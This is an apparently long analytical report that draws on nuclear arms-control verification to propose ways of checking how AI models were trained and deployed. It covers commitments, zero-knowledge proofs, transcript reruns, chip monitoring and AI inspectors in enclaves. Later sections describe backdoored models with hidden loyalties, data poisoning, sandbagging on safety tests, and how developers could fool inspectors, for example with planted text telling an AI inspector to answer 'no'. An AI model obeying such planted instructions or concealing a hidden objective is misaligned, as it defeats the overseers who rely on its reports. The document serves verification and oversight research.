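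| What may they do? | Look at the pipework, take radiation readings, check seals and, since the 1990s, wipe surfaces to collect traces of uranium |

These terms work because inspectors can look for evidence of cheating without seeing inside the centrifuges. To make bomb material, an operator would normally have to reconnect the cascades or bring in extra equipment to feed and withdraw gas, and an inspector can see both from the walkway. Uranium-235 also gives off gamma rays that pass through a pipe wall, so a detector held against the pipe can show whether the gas is enriched far above the declared level. The casing hides the valuable design details, such as the rotor, its bearings and its speed. In two hours, an operator can put away documents but probably can't rebuild a cascade.

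The small number of visits limits what inspectors can catch. If they come at random times and recognise any misuse they see, 12 visits a year give them a 63 per cent chance of arriving during misuse that lasts 30 days. With 4 visits, the chance falls to 28 per cent. Seals and surface samples help because they preserve evidence between visits.

Some kinds of cheating would leave the pipes and radiation readings in the hall looking normal. For example, an operator could feed in undeclared uranium, enrich it to the usual 4 per cent and secretly remove the product. A hidden plant could then turn this low-enriched uranium into bomb material with much less work than natural uranium would need. Detecting this requires measuring everything that flows through the declared plant, and the PPPL report describes automatic scales and enrichment monitors that could help. Visits to a declared plant also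 can't reveal an undeclared one. Iran was already building its large plant at Natanz when an exile group exposed it in 2002.

The best-known theft of centrifuge designs was by an employee, not an inspector, and took place before the project began. In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch company that did research for the shared European programme. He took what he had learned to Pakistan, which used it to enrich uranium for its bombs.

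### Why neither side trusts the light

Nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow have mostly counted missiles, submarines and bombers, which are easier to count than warheads. If a treaty also covered warheads in storage, inspectors would need to check that an object awaiting dismantlement is a real warhead. Otherwise a country could dismantle fakes and keep its weapons. But a detailed scan would reveal the warhead's design, which its owner wants to hide from adversaries and anyone else who might copy it.

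The traditional solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the sensitive measurement, analyses it internally and shows only a green or red light. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, distinguishes two ways to decide which light to show. In the attribute approach, the device checks agreed properties, such as whether the object contains at least a certain mass of plutonium. An owner who knows the minimum can remove any plutonium above it without failing that check. In the template approach, the device compares the object with a warhead that the inspectors already accept as genuine. This catches more kinds of cheating, but the comparison involves much more secret information.

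Both sides have to trust the device. The owner must be sure that it has no hidden memory or transmitter that gives the inspector the measurements, and the inspector must be sure that no hidden switch turns the light green for a fake warhead. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* describes both dangers. The owner will probably keep the device before the inspection and could tamper with it then. The owner will also not want the inspector to take the device apart afterwards, because it may still hold secret data. The evaluators in the Gemini test had a similar problem, because Google owned the machine.

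### Preloaded detectors and a random choice

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston looked for a measurement that would never record the secret. They borrowed from zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true and reveal nothing else. Their 2012 paper explains the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold equal numbers of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that she did so. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair, and Bob counts again. If the totals match, the bags almost certainly held the same number, but Bob can't work out what it was.

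*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), published in Nature, uses bubbles in place of the marbles. A source fires neutrons at the object, and detectors behind it record those that pass through. Each detector contains tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them, so it needs no electronics that either side could rig. The owner secretly exposes the detectors to neutrons beforehand, so that each already holds the complement of the bubble count expected from the object.

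Suppose the two sides agree on a total of 1,000 bubbles per detector. At one position, a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 300 bubbles, so the owner preloads 700. At another position, behind denser material, it lets through only enough to make 100, so the owner preloads 900. After the test both detectors contain about 1,000 bubbles, so the inspector learns nothing about the warhead's shape. If a fake lets through enough neutrons to make 450 bubbles at the first position, the total there is 1,150. The inspector would notice the difference, because chance normally moves a count of 1,000 by about 32.

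Even the random variation in the totals must reveal nothing about the object. If the owner could put exactly 700 bubbles in a detector, only the other 300 would vary by chance, and repeated totals would typically differ from 1,000 by about 17 instead of 32. An inspector could work out the secret 300 from that smaller spread. Preloading with neutrons avoids this because the preload also varies by chance, so the totals vary as much as the inspector would expect from 1,000 neutron hits with no object present.

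The owner could still cheat by preparing a preload that matches a fake. The inspector therefore decides at the last moment which detectors to use with which object. Suppose there is one trusted warhead and one fake, with a matching set of detectors for each. Both totals come out flat if the inspector pairs them as the owner hoped, but half the time both pairs are mismatched and the totals are uneven, which exposes the cheat. The chance of escaping detection for ten rounds is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024.

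Real measurements are less reliable, so the table also shows what happens if the test misses a wrong pairing 10 per cent of the time, and how often an honest owner would fail at least once if each round had a 1 per cent false-alarm rate.

| Rounds | Cheat escapes, perfect test | Cheat escapes, 10% of wrong pairings missed | Honest owner fails at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55% | 1% |
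| 5 | 3.1% | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.25% | 9.6% |

More rounds catch more cheats but also produce more false alarms, so the two sides have to agree in advance on what happens after a single failure.

The team simulated some fairly subtle changes. In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, slides from a talk at Los Alamos, Glaser and Goldston (2015) show one in which the owner has removed 543 grams of tungsten, 7 per cent of the total, from the outer ring of a test object. They also model replacing weapons-grade plutonium with a less suitable grade, using slower neutrons because fast ones reveal shape better than they reveal differences in grade.

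### A test with metal cubes

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the method on two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium under an aluminium hood. Each of the seven detectors behind the cubes had an agreed total of about 1,200 bubbles, built up over ten exposures.

An arrangement identical to the reference gave totals that varied only as much as chance would predict. The team then tried four fakes, made by swapping the pattern from left to right, adding a steel cube, removing a steel cube, and replacing a steel cube with an aluminium one. The first three stood out clearly. The aluminium substitution gave a result that a genuine object would produce by chance about once in 77 tests. It would have passed if the two sides had agreed to reject only results rarer than 1 in 100. Philippe and colleagues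 suggest a stricter criterion or repeated tests for such small changes.

The experiment showed that the physics works on simple objects, using one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. Philippe and colleagues also calculate the odds of cheating successfully in a larger inspection, where the owner presents one genuine reference warhead and nine fakes and prepares a matching preload for each. The inspector has a 1 in 10 chance of giving the genuine preload to the genuine warhead, which lets the cheating succeed. Otherwise it succeeds only if the measurement misses the mismatch, which they assume happens 10 per cent of the time. The total chance of success is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 per cent, before any repetition.

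### Objections from a weapons laboratory

Specialists at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, spent a day on the proposal in September 2014. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015), in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, point out that a match shows only that the objects are alike, and they could all be empty containers. The inspectors therefore need a warhead they already trust, and they have to guard it between inspections. Glaser and his co-authors suggest taking one from a deployed missile, since a country is unlikely to defend itself with fakes. The Sandia specialists thought this might give some confidence but saw no way to do without a trusted warhead.

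The proof also protects the secret only if the test goes well. In a conference paper, *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, the Sandia group notes that if the neutron source failed to switch on, the inspector would see the entire preload and could infer the design from it. A slightly misplaced warhead would produce too many bubbles on one side of each edge and too few on the other, revealing its outline. Errors too small to notice in one test could add up over many. This risk helps deter cheating, because an owner who presents a fake might reveal the real weapon's design, but an honest owner could also reveal it through a technician's mistake.

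Glaser and Goldston propose a safeguard against such accidents. Someone photographs the detectors after the test but leaves the film undeveloped. The owner then examines the detectors in private and releases them only if they show nothing sensitive. The inspector can compare the released detectors with the developed photographs to check that the owner changed nothing.

Sandia's panel was more enthusiastic about the inspector's last-minute choice, which works with many kinds of measurement. It also noted an awkward difference from mathematical zero-knowledge proofs. In those, Bob is convinced but can't use the record of his conversation with Alice to convince anyone else, because he could have invented it. But in arms control, other countries want to know that the two sides haven't colluded. The public would want the same assurance about an AI developer and its evaluator.

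No arms treaty has yet used the method. Other physicists have tested a version that hides the object behind a secret metal filter. According to *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, the inspector can still work out the combined mass and composition of the warhead and filter, which puts an upper limit on what the warhead contains. Including one or two kilograms of plutonium in the filter would make that limit too loose to be useful.

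### Coe and Vaynman's trade-off

Such methods are meant to solve a problem that, according to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), has prevented many agreements. Two rivals could both save money by agreeing not to arm, but they seldom do. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman argue that a country could remove this fear by letting inspectors go anywhere, but often refuses because they would see things that would help its enemy fight it.

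In their model, a deal has to satisfy two requirements. Monitoring must make cheating unattractive, and it must not reveal so much that the inspecting country would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If one leaves out a small discount for future benefits, the first requirement is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the deal's total savings for both sides and the most the inspecting country can offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off a cheater is if it succeeds than if it is caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying.

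Suppose S is 10, G is 40, k is 1 and λ is 0.1. Monitoring then has to detect at least 22 per cent of attempts. If new technology doubles λ to 0.2, the figure rises to 63 per cent. Suppose also that inspections that detect more than half of attempts would reveal how to destroy the country's defences. A deal is then possible in the first case but not in the second, although both countries would gain from one. Coe and Vaynman show that without this danger, some level of monitoring would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

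Their clearest historical example is Iraq after 1991. To verify that Iraq had given up its banned weapons, inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the office that had hidden the weapons programmes. That office also protected Saddam, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had reportedly infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the visits. The United States took this as a sign of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003, but there were no hidden weapons.

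Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could see under construction, but not aircraft or armies. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had. In the 1980s American negotiators first demanded inspections anywhere at any time to verify a ban on medium-range missiles, then realised they couldn't accept such inspections themselves. The final treaty used narrower inspections, including a sensor outside a missile factory that was in effect an information barrier, because it could recognise a banned missile without revealing details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals objected to inspections more to hide incompetence than to protect military power.

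Coe and Vaynman chose three very different settings, which together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. But three settings are too few to show how often the trade-off was decisive, and other explanations fit some of the same facts. For example, Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West, so even if the military risk had stayed the same, he might have accepted inspections that his predecessors would have refused.

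### Applying the nuclear methods to AI

The rules for cascade halls suit facts that an AI developer can show without revealing its methods. An evaluator might arrive unannounced and check whether the monitoring system is on, which model customers are using and whether anyone has disabled an alarm. These facts are the equivalent of the pipes. The architecture, however, is the equivalent of the rotor. It determines whether a model can plan without writing its plan down, and no agreed route would let an evaluator check for that ability without also learning about the architecture.

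Surprise visits are also less effective against software. Someone who has reconnected a cascade needs time to put it back, but a developer could switch a monitoring system back on in seconds. If the system had been off for two days, 12 random visits a year would have about a 6 per cent chance of catching the gap. Evaluators would do better with a record that the developer can't alter afterwards, which would work like a seal on a pipe.

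Random selection also works well for inspecting AI developers. Suppose a developer says that 100 servers all run the model that passed an audit, but 20 of them run another version. An evaluator who tests ten servers at random has about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 20. The developer would have to record each server's fingerprint before the evaluator chooses, so that it cannot swap the software afterwards. Comparing fingerprints is easier than comparing warhead measurements, because fingerprints have no random noise. Researchers are also developing mathematical zero-knowledge proofs for AI models, which can show more than whether two things match.

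AI inspectors, however, have no equivalent of the trusted warhead. Nuclear inspectors can assume that a warhead on a deployed missile is genuine, but widespread use of an AI model doesn't show that it is safe. If a new model perfectly matched one already in use, that would prove only that the two were the same, including their faults.

Inspectors can also account for uranium in a way they can't for software. If someone takes 25 kilograms from a store, the store holds 25 kilograms less, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. A country could dismantle a warhead under supervision and hand over its plutonium, but a developer that deleted a dangerous model in front of witnesses could still have a copy elsewhere, with no missing material to reveal it.

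A method is even harder to control, because an inspector can memorize it. The Sandia group observes that arms-control specialists treat showing an inspector something as equivalent to handing it over. OpenAI and Anthropic instead let evaluators see some secrets and rely on contracts to stop them from disclosing what they saw. In one respect, this is riskier in AI than it would be with centrifuges, because a rival AI developer already has the chips and may need only a sentence or two of explanation. Pakistan needed years and many foreign suppliers to turn Khan's knowledge into working machines.

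A warhead design can remain dangerous for decades, while rivals may discover a training method on their own within months. An AI developer can therefore usually accept a risk of leaks that would be unacceptable for a warhead design.

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is likely to be severe for any agreement between countries to limit AI methods. They say warships should be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar importance, because warships are large and look unlike anything civilian. The biggest data centres are also large, but the same building can serve hospitals and armies. AI methods are more like cyber weapons. If a secret improvement could quickly give one country a large lead, λ and G would both be high, and inspectors would have to look closely at the research the country most wanted to hide.

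Coe and Vaynman suggest a third-party monitor that reports only whether a country is complying, but one side can infiltrate the monitor, as happened in Iraq. A monitor for AI developers would be just as tempting a target.

The problem is easier inside one country, because a government can compel a company to accept inspection. The European Commission doesn't need OpenAI's consent to demand its source code. The United States and China have no such power over each other, so neither will admit the other's inspectors unless it expects inspections to make it safer.

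## Proving how a model was trained, and using an AI system as the inspector

An enclave test like Google's shows how a finished model answers a set of questions, but not how the developer made it. Training records could show that, but they contain the methods it most wants to protect, and the developer could have edited them. Several proposals are meant to prove facts about training without revealing the records. They work best for facts that a computer can count or recalculate. For harder questions, an AI system could read the records in a sealed environment, report a verdict and then be erased.

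### Committing to a rule in advance

The basic idea is older than today's chatbots. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) discusses computer programs that make decisions about people, such as which taxpayers to audit. If a tax agency published its selection rule, cheats would adjust their returns to avoid an audit. If it keeps the rule secret, taxpayers can't tell whether the agency followed a rule at all or picked on a political opponent.

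The solution starts with a cryptographic commitment. Before the tax year begins, the agency adds a long random number to the file containing its rule and publishes a fingerprint of the two together. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the rule, but the agency can't later find a different rule that matches it. When the agency audits someone, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule selects that person's tax return. The taxpayer learns that the agency followed a rule fixed in advance, but not what the rule is. A court with the power to see the rule could check that it is lawful and use the fingerprint to confirm that the agency had handed over the right file.

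The random number is necessary because some secrets are easy to guess. Suppose a developer published a fingerprint of the number of layers in its model without the random number. A rival could calculate the fingerprint of every number from 1 to 1,000 in less than a second and see which one matched.

Researchers have proposed similar systems for government secrets. In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, judges, police and companies publish commitments to surveillance orders and prove that they acted consistently, without alerting suspects. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017) covers cases where even the rules are secret, and uses a public ledger so nobody can backdate a record.

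An AI developer could commit to its training data in the same way, so that it could not substitute a cleaner dataset after a scandal. But it could also commit to ten datasets and later reveal whichever looked best. An inspector therefore has to establish that the developer trained the model on the dataset it revealed.

Following a rule consistently doesn't make the rule fair. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) replied to Kroll and colleagues that technical tools can't guarantee that a program is unbiased, because the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code. For example, if police have searched one neighbourhood far more than others, a program that learns from their records can apply the same rule to everyone and still treat that neighbourhood unfairly.

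### Zero-knowledge proofs for neural networks

To prove something about a neural network without showing the verifier its weights, the developer first commits to the weights. It then runs the model and produces a proof that the committed weights give a certain output for a certain input.

Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of a neural network's work is multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that A times B equals C, where each is a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns. Multiplying A by B the ordinary way takes 64 billion multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random column of numbers, multiply it by B and then by A, and compare the result with C times the same column. This takes only 48 million multiplications and will almost certainly reveal any error in C. Zero-knowledge systems use more elaborate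 random checks that work on commitments, so the tables stay hidden. For steps that aren't simple arithmetic, the proof shows that each result appears in a public table of correct values.

Proving how a model answered a question is much easier than proving how it got its weights, because training repeats a longer calculation thousands of times. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares its own system with several others that prove facts about training. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measures zkLLM, a system that proves a language model's output.

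| System | Weights in the model | What the proof covers | Time to produce it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT | 1,000 | Training of a simple statistical model | 10 minutes, plus about an hour for the commitment | 350 MB |
| ZKAudit | 3.5 million | One training step | 328 seconds | 9 kB |
| Kaizen | 10.1 million | One training step | 882 seconds | 1.6 MB |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | One run of a finished model | 388 seconds | 183 kB |
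| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | One test result on 512 tokens | 131 seconds, estimated | 17 to 20 MB for models about a tenth as large |

Proving 18,000 training steps at Kaizen's speed would take half a year, even for a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a single step for a trillion-weight model would take almost three years on the same equipment. A developer could split the work among many machines, but proving the whole training run would still take far more computation than the training itself.

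Liang and colleagues therefore leave out the training and prove only a result:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts text, and the range of scores it will accept.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts.
4. The developer runs the model on them and proves the score.

Because the auditor chooses the texts after the commitment, the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The inspector's last-minute choice of detectors in the warhead test serves the same purpose.

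The 131-second figure is the sum of timings for separate operations on made-up numbers, so it doesn't describe a finished proof for a real model of that size. In 2024, zkLLM did report complete proofs for a model with 13 billion weights, each taking less than 15 minutes. Size may be a smaller obstacle to proving test results than to proving training. Liang and colleagues estimate that a model 104 times as large takes only 8.3 times as long to prove. The commitment takes about two minutes per billion weights, so a trillion would take roughly a day and a half, but the developer can reuse it for later tests.

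Mathematical proofs remove the need to trust a chip's manufacturer, but this system hides less than the enclave in the Gemini test. It hides the weights, but the auditor has to know the architecture, which a leading developer may want to protect even more. The developer also sees the test texts and could train its next model on them.

Smaller or faster proofs have other drawbacks. *NanoZK* (2026) proves one part of a layer at a time. Each proof is 3.2 to 3.7 kB regardless of the layer's width, so its size doesn't reveal the width. However, the tests covered only widths up to 768, the width of the smallest GPT-2. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* lets a customer check a result in about 12 milliseconds by examining one path through the network. But each proof is about 3.4 MB and shows the customer the model's weights along that path.

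A proven score can give some clues about how a model was trained. Liang and colleagues cite a case in which extra training on biomedical text lowered a model's loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. An unusually low loss on one article may mean that the model memorised it, which could interest the article's publisher. However, Liang and colleagues warn against reading their proof as a guarantee of a model's origin or safety.

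### Rerunning random parts of the training

A verifier can learn more by repeating some of the training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that developers keep a training transcript containing the settings, the data in the order the model saw them, and copies of the weights saved during training, called checkpoints. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints, trains from the earlier one on the data listed between them, and sees whether the result matches the later one.

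The match won't be exact, because small differences in the chips' arithmetic add up. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) compare the mismatch with the distance that the weights moved during the segment:

error = distance between the rerun and reported endpoints ÷ average distance of those endpoints from the start

If the weights moved about 10 units and the rerun ended 0.1 units from the reported checkpoint, the error is about 1 per cent. The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below an agreed limit.

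The developer has to commit to the whole transcript before the verifier chooses segments. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed using a hash tree, which makes this practical. The developer takes a fingerprint of every file, then of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until only one is left, which it publishes. To show later that a certain file was among a million, it needs to reveal only the file and 20 fingerprints.

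If 1 per cent of the segments are false, a verifier who checks 300 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. Each check has a 99 per cent chance of missing, so the probability that all 300 miss is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. The number of checks needed depends on the share of false segments and very little on the length of the training run.

The storage needed depends on how many segments the developer divides the training run into. The table assumes a model with a trillion 16-bit weights, so each checkpoint is 2 terabytes. Including the additional numbers that training algorithms need to resume would make the files several times larger.

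| Segments | Storage for checkpoints | Share of the training that 300 checks repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 terabytes | 30% |
| 10,000 | 20,000 terabytes | 3% |
| 100,000 | 200,000 terabytes | 0.3% |

The last column also gives the chance of catching a developer that lied about only one segment. Random checks are therefore good at catching a developer that hid a large part of its training, but they can easily miss one that slipped in a few documents.

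Choi and colleagues found a way to examine every segment with little compute. A model's memorisation of a text is strongest just after it trains on that text. They measure memorisation by subtracting the model's loss on the text from its average loss on texts it never trained on. If the developer reported the data honestly, the difference for each segment's texts should usually peak at the first checkpoint after that segment. Testing 1 per cent of the texts in each segment takes about 1.3 per cent as much compute as the original training.

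Researchers tried this test on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained for 18,000 steps, and simulated several ways of cheating. When they joined the start of one training run to the end of another, the model's memory of the earlier texts suddenly disappeared. Invented checkpoints between two real ones showed no sign that the model had just learned the listed texts. The test could also detect that a developer had skipped some of the data it claimed to use.

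Secretly adding data was harder to detect, because the verifier can't test texts it doesn't know about. The memory test missed it completely. But when Choi and colleagues added 5 per cent computer code to one segment, the weights moved unusually far, and rerunning the segment exposed the difference. They concede that a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection.

A dishonest developer could also try to invent a complete training history that ends in the right weights. The simplest trick is to claim that the finished weights were the random starting point. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues calculate both the starting weights and the order of the data from a fingerprint of the dataset. Changing a single character of the data then changes the order of all the data, so the developer can't secretly edit the dataset afterwards.

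This defence requires the whole dataset to exist before training begins, so it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model's own attempts become the data. This is a serious gap because developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models.

### Who may rerun a segment

Anyone who reruns a segment of training in the ordinary way needs the data, settings and code, and so learns much of the method. Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier can be trusted to keep these secret. That assumption could hold for an official at the EU's AI Office, but not for a rival or a foreign government.

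For parties that don't trust each other, Shavit proposes using a group of computers that both sides have inspected and that have no outside connection. The developer first gives the verifier only fingerprints of the transcript. It later loads the real files into these computers, where a program checks that the files match the fingerprints, reruns the chosen segments and reports whether they passed, so no person on the verifier's side has to read the method. The same computers can check whether the training followed an agreed rule, such as a limit on reinforcement learning.

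The shared computers would have to reproduce the developer's training closely, which is difficult if the developer uses its own special chips. To reduce the work, Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer repeat a chosen segment on its own machines, saving checkpoints more often, so that the verifier can then pick a smaller piece. If a segment covers 1,000 steps, two rounds of dividing by ten leave only 10 steps to rerun. But the verifier may pick an honest piece of a dishonest segment.

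### Records made by the chips

A developer could provide a perfect transcript of one training run while keeping another run secret. To catch secret runs, Shavit proposes that AI chips copy the weights held in their memory at random moments and keep a fingerprint of each copy. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to account for every fingerprint they found with a training transcript.

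Shavit estimated how many inspectors this would need if the world had 10 million chips, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100. To have a 90 per cent chance of detecting any training run of about 10^25 operations within a month of its end, inspectors would have to check roughly 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 a year, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. Larger training runs are easier to find because they use more chips.

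The estimate depends on knowing who owns every chip, and many existing chips lack the necessary security features. The same chips run climate models and other scientific programs, and Shavit found no simple way to tell from a chip whether it is training an AI model. Some chips would therefore be exempt, and a developer could try to hide its training among them.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes moving more of the inspector's job into the hardware. Each AI chip would share a sealed case with a second, simpler processor, called a guarantee processor. This processor would monitor all data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip, and some of the activity inside it. It could sign statements about the chip's work. If someone tried to open the case, a separate mechanism would erase the signing key and might also permanently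 disable the AI chip.

If the processors in a data centre combined their records, a developer could prove, for example, that it had trained a model with fewer than 10^26 operations without revealing the exact number. It might also be able to prove claims about the model's architecture or training technique. The processors could also enforce rules, for instance by stopping a training run that went over a limit. Their owner might set the rules, or several governments might have to agree on them.

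Nobody seems to have built the complete system. Today's enclaves provide some of its parts, such as encryption and signed statements about software. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to compromise on security. Their hardest requirement is a case that even a government can't open undetected. The 2025 attacks on enclaves suggest that today's products are far from meeting it. Every government involved would also want to check the design and watch the factories.

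### Claims that nobody can write as a computation

A proof needs a claim that a program can check. A program can count the operations in a training run, search a dataset for documents on a banned list, or calculate a test score. But nobody knows how to write a program that checks whether a developer trained a hidden loyalty into its model.

Suppose a model gives honest advice except when a certain company is under investigation, when it quietly steers people away from the evidence. A verifier can prove how the model answers a million questions, but its loyalty to the company may appear only in response to others. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible 20-token questions, far too many to test. In 2022, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a secret trigger in a model that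 no practical amount of questioning will find.

A complete and honest transcript wouldn't solve this problem either, because it would show which documents the developer used but not which were meant to create the loyalty. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic and British institutes found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a simple trigger in models with up to 13 billion weights. If a verifier drew 1 per cent of the training documents at random, it would have a 92 per cent chance of drawing at least one of the 250, but somebody would still have to read the sample and recognise the planted document.

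Petrie and colleagues face the same difficulty when they consider developers that train a model to do badly on safety tests. They think their chips could plausibly help verify that a developer hadn't done this, but that it would be very hard while protecting secrets. The verifier has to understand what the training was for, which requires access to details the developer doesn't want outsiders to understand.

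### Letting an AI system read the secrets

A possible way out is to use an inspector that can understand the records and then lose all memory of them. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, propose that an AI model act as the trusted third party between people who don't trust each other. In one of their examples, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data unsafely, and the company doesn't want to show its code. They agree on four things:

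- the model that will do the inspection;
- the exact question it will answer;
- what it may read;
- what it may say, in this case only "yes" or "no".

The model reads the code in a sealed environment and gives its answer, and both sides learn whether it is "yes". The environment then resets, so the model keeps nothing. An AI developer could use the same arrangement to let a model search its training code, data and internal messages for signs of a hidden loyalty.

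In another example, a public model could read private code and check it against the user's concerns. This would have helped in the Gemini pilot, where AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect all of Google's code. Shumailov and colleagues call the result a soft guarantee because it depends on the model's judgement rather than a mathematical proof.

Each side can also send its own AI system. Shumailov and colleagues imagine research groups that want to know whether they are working on the same problem. Their models read the groups' private notes in a shared enclave, discuss them, and release only a yes or no. *NDAI Agreements*, a 2025 paper by Matthew Stephenson and colleagues, applies a similar idea to inventions. A buyer won't pay for an idea without seeing it, but no longer needs to pay after seeing it. If AI agents handle the disclosure and the payment inside an enclave, the inventor can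 reveal the idea safely. Two AI developers could use a shared enclave in the same way to find out whether they had discovered the same dangerous flaw.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a prototype in which three models with between 7 and 9 billion weights ran in an enclave and answered questions about private texts. The tasks were unrelated to AI training, but they tested whether such a model can keep information secret. Under hostile questioning, the unprotected models repeated protected details in 49 to 100 per cent of answers. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such questioning, and added one check to detect leaks in each answer and another to rewrite answers that contained them. These measures cut the rate to about 5 per cent or less.

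If even 3 per cent of answers leak a secret and a rival can ask 50 questions, the chance of at least one leak is 78 per cent. A model that can output only "yes" or "no" can't repeat a sentence from the training recipe, so restricting its output protects secrets better than training it to be discreet.

### Who trains the inspector

Both sides have reason to worry about who trained the AI inspector. It might overlook the developer's faults if the developer trained it, or raise false alarms to damage the developer if a rival or foreign government did. Proving that the inspector has no hidden loyalty is as hard as proving it for the model under inspection.

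An open model that neither side made is the obvious compromise. Both sides can study the model beforehand, and the enclave can prove that it is running the agreed weights. But as Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge, anyone with a copy can search for inputs that fool the model. A developer could rehearse the inspection repeatedly, adjusting its files until they passed. Open models also tend to lag behind the best closed ones, so the inspector would probably be less capable than the model whose training it had to judge.

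The two sides could agree on ten AI inspectors and choose one at random after the developer has committed to its files. The developer would then have to be able to fool most of them to feel confident of passing. This helps less if all ten were trained on similar data and have the same blind spots.

Shumailov and colleagues assume that someone has already vetted the model. Probably the best way to vet it is to test it on cases where the answer is known. Anthropic ran such an exercise with people in 2025, when it trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only question the model failed. This supports giving inspectors access to the records. Later that year, an Anthropic AI agent found the objective in only 13 per cent of its attempts, or 42 per cent when the company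 combined the results of many attempts. AI systems have improved a lot since then, but the exercise involved an objective that Anthropic knew how to plant, and a developer with more time might hide one better.

In their own test, Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, whether each of 1,000 small graphs was coloured so that no two connected points shared a colour. It was right only 35 per cent of the time and recognised 14 per cent of the correct colourings. An ordinary program can check this perfectly, and the model was better at writing such a program than at answering directly. An AI inspector should therefore probably write programs for anything it can count and use its own judgement only for questions about meaning.

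### How a developer could fool it

The easiest way to fool an inspector is to give it the wrong files, such as an innocent dataset that the developer never used. The enclave can prove which files the inspector read, but not that the developer trained the model on them. Commitments and reruns are therefore still necessary, because they can show that the records are genuine. The AI system can then judge what the records mean.

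Genuine files can also contain text meant to manipulate the inspector, such as a training document that instructs any AI system reading it to answer "no". Developers collect much of their data from the web, so a developer could plausibly deny having planted the document.

Even a careful inspector may miss some influences when reading a model's training data. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists developed the same preference, although the lists never mentioned owls. This worked only when both models had started from the same or closely matched weights. An inspector reading the numbers would have found nothing wrong. It would have had to trace the lists to the model that generated them and examine that model.

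Reading all the data would also take a lot of computation. Choi and colleagues assume that reading a text takes a model about a third as much computation as training on it, so an inspector as large as the model under inspection would use about a third of the original training computation to read all the data once. Reading a sample would take much less, but the inspector might miss the one document that explained the others.

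### What the verdict gives away

Even a yes-or-no answer can reveal a method, so a developer would want to limit the number of questions and approve their wording. The regulator would object if the approved questions didn't cover what it suspected.

A bare "yes" is also hard to act on. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 training runs contain a hidden loyalty, and the inspector detects 80 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of the rest. It would flag 16 runs with a hidden loyalty and 49 without one, so only about a quarter of its alarms would be correct. No court should fine a company on that evidence, and an honest developer couldn't defend itself against an accusation with no reasons.

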